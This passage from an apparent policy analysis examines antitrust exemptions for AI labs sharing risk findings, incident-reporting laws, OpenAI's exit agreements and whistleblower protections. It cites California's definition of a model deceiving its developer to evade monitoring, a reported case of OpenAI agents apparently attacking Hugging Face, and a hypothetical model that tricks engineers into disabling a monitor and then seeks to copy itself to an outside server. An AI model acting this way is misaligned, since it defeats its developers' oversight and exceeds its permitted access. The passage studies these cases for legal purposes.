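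The provision on delay is more contentious. Both texts rule out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts when companies exchange information about risks, but the wording doesn't extend that safeguard to coordinated delay. Latta's text would also keep the companies' notices secret, so C might never learn that A and B had agreed to wait. The attorney general or the FTC could ask a court to stop companies they thought were acting in bad faith, and a finding of bad faith by either agency would remove the exemption. That gives C some protection but makes A and B less certain that they will stay exempt.

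Banks and Schiff introduced a stand-alone bill on 23 July. The press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention coordinated delay. Google and the advocacy group Encode AI supported the bill. Encode AI co-director Sunny Gandhi argued that companies would lose their excuse for staying silent about threats.

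It is unclear whether either version will become law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured the exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. That fits the claim by Bloomberg's unnamed source, which Asianet Newsable repeated, but neither account shows what the final bill will contain. At the start of December, lawmakers were still trying to add chip export limits to the defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The stand-alone bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). Bills that this Congress does not pass before the next one convenes in January 2027 will lapse.

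Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was personally suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because new rules could keep challengers out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Smaller developers had the same fear. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under a waiver.

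OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent for cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought existing law could accommodate such cooperation. He said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane was defending talks about safety while Amodei also wanted competitors to agree on a pace. Existing law treats such talks very differently from an agreement on pace.

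Even a company that expects to win in court may want the Justice Department's position in writing. The department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan. It normally publishes the request and its reply, so A and B could ask about a general procedure for warnings but could not describe A's finding. The letter also does not bind state attorneys general or private companies, and a private company that wins an antitrust case can collect three times its loss.

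Suppose that A gains 5 by warning B, and that A's lawyers see a 2% chance that a competitor will sue successfully over a loss of 100. Damages would be three times the loss, or 300, so the expected cost would be 6. A would stay silent even though its lawyers were 98% confident that no such suit would succeed. If leaving release dates and training plans out of the warning cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected cost would fall to 1.5 and A would send it.

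The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled antitrust experts it had assembled. Most who replied opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so the poll is better evidence of the arguments than of the balance of opinion. One respondent wanted prompt answers to requests for review letters and warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

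Companies have had little general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. Ferguson himself complained that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

New guidance would probably be enough for warnings like A's, with less risk of shielding a cartel. It would help much less with a joint delay, which resembles a restriction on output. Even a complete American exemption would not protect the companies from the European Commission, which enforces its own competition law.

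### Who must report an incident

Companies that can share a finding with each other may also have to report it to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require some developers to report incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for these duties, with fines possible a year later |
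| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents, on lines similar to California's | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
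| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Confidentiality | Public-records requests do not reach the reports | Officials may withhold trade secrets under the state's public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

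The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury resulting from unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If thieves copied A's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, A would not have to report the theft under this definition. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives a developer five days to report such a theft.

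A's original finding is probably not an incident under any of the three laws, because a test that reveals a dangerous capability has not harmed anyone. Officials may still learn some of it, because large developers must send California a summary, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer could mention biological risk in that summary without describing the reward change.

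It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has complied. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the law required a report to California, it was due by 4 August, three weeks before OpenAI published its account. Whether the law required one is debatable, because nobody is known to have been hurt and California would have had to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth definition requires. The public cannot request these reports, so the absence of a published one does not show that OpenAI failed to file.

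Congress may replace these state rules. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill that would make the largest developers report critical incidents to federal regulators, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill's authors later moved its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. By late November, Lori Trahan, one of the act's two authors, was reworking it to expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

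### Can sharing become a shelter?

The Frontier Model Forum fears that reporting duties will make companies share less, so it wants officials to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting. Many useful warnings concern near misses or odd signals that do not count as incidents, and a broad reporting rule could discourage companies from mentioning them. The Forum also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies have to explain the cause before they know it.

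This separation could, however, hide incidents from regulators. Suppose A's model evades its monitoring and A tells the Forum's other members. If whatever passes through the Forum is exempt from reporting, A can inform five competitors without telling the state. The competitors have some reason to accept this, because they may want the same treatment when their own models fail.

The Forum's argument supports a narrower rule, under which sharing an incident neither creates nor removes a duty to report it. Reporting a near miss would stay voluntary after A shared it, and reporting a critical incident would stay mandatory. The FAA's rule against using pilots' confidential reports to NASA to punish them has a similar limit, since it excludes accidents and crimes. The narrower rule would still discourage some sharing, because a competitor who hears about an incident might tell the regulator, but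 it would not give A an easy way to avoid an existing duty.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Regulators may learn of a hidden incident only if an employee tells them, and a company can use contracts to discourage that. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*) that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said this equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

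Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with such terms, including some documents he had signed. His signature doesn't prove that he read the terms, but it made his claim not to have known harder to accept. Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless it had also agreed not to criticize them.

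OpenAI did not release anyone from the duty to protect confidential information. A former employee could now call a launch reckless but might still break a contract by publishing the test results that showed why. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff take concerns about risk to their boards, regulators and suitable independent organisations. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

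In July *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. The commission's rules bar companies from obstructing reports to it. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures.

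California's SB 53 partly fills the gap that the letter described. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it may not punish them for reporting one. These protections apply even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

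The law protects only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A salesperson who reported such a risk would have to rely on older laws, and this law would not protect a safety tester who went to a newspaper.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people, covering contractors as well as employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would protect reports of AI security flaws and substantial dangers to public safety, and would prevent employers from using contracts to waive these rights. In September 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo complained that no serious AI bill had yet reached the House floor, Saxena reported. Grassley's bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then.

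### A rival's incident, learned in confidence

Suppose that A tells B's head of safety, under their non-disclosure agreement, that one of A's models deceived A's engineers into switching off a monitor during ordinary work and then looked for a way to copy itself to an outside server. Nobody was hurt. A thinks the incident probably meets California's fourth definition, but three weeks later it mentions that it has not filed a report and does not intend to.

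B has no duty to report under SB 53, because a developer must report only incidents that involve its own models. The EU's rules likewise put the duty on the model's provider. The agreement's exception for compelled disclosure would normally let B comply if a court or regulator ordered it to hand over what it knew, but B cannot rely on that exception before it receives such an order.

Whether B may report voluntarily is less clear. California's emergency office must accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers, so it would probably accept B's. But B promised to use the information only for agreed purposes, and the Frontier Model Forum's published list of uses does not include reporting another member to a regulator, so A could sue for breach of contract. American courts often refuse to enforce a promise to hide a crime, but A's failure to report carries a civil fine,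 so B could not count on the same treatment. Still, A might struggle to prove a loss from a confidential report to an agency that A itself should have notified.

B's head of safety may have better protection than B does. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives an individual immunity from trade-secret claims for disclosing a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The whistleblower section of SB 53 probably does not help her, because it concerns dangers and violations by an employee's own company. But in *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013), a state appeals court held that California's general whistleblower law can protect employees who report violations by third parties.

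Timing matters under both laws. If she reports on the third day, A still has 12 days to file and may not have broken any law. By the third week, she has much better grounds to believe it has. If she worked in the EU, she could also rely on its whistleblower directive, which covers breaches at organisations that people deal with through their work. An employee responsible for safety at A would be in the strongest position, because SB 53 directly protects such employees if they go to the attorney general.

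So B's head of safety might be free to report what B has promised to keep secret. This is awkward for both sides. A may have confided in B because it expected silence, and B is not allowed to punish her for a protected report, even if A then stops sharing.

A and B can avoid much of this uncertainty by adding a clause before either has an incident to hide. Under the clause, if A tells B about an incident that the law requires A to report, A must file the report on time and send B confirmation. If the confirmation does not arrive, B may give the regulator the facts it needs, but not the training details. A might then tell B nothing until A's lawyers have decided whether an incident is reportable, which could take most of the 15 days. The clause should therefore let A send an immediate warning with just enough detail for B to check its own models.
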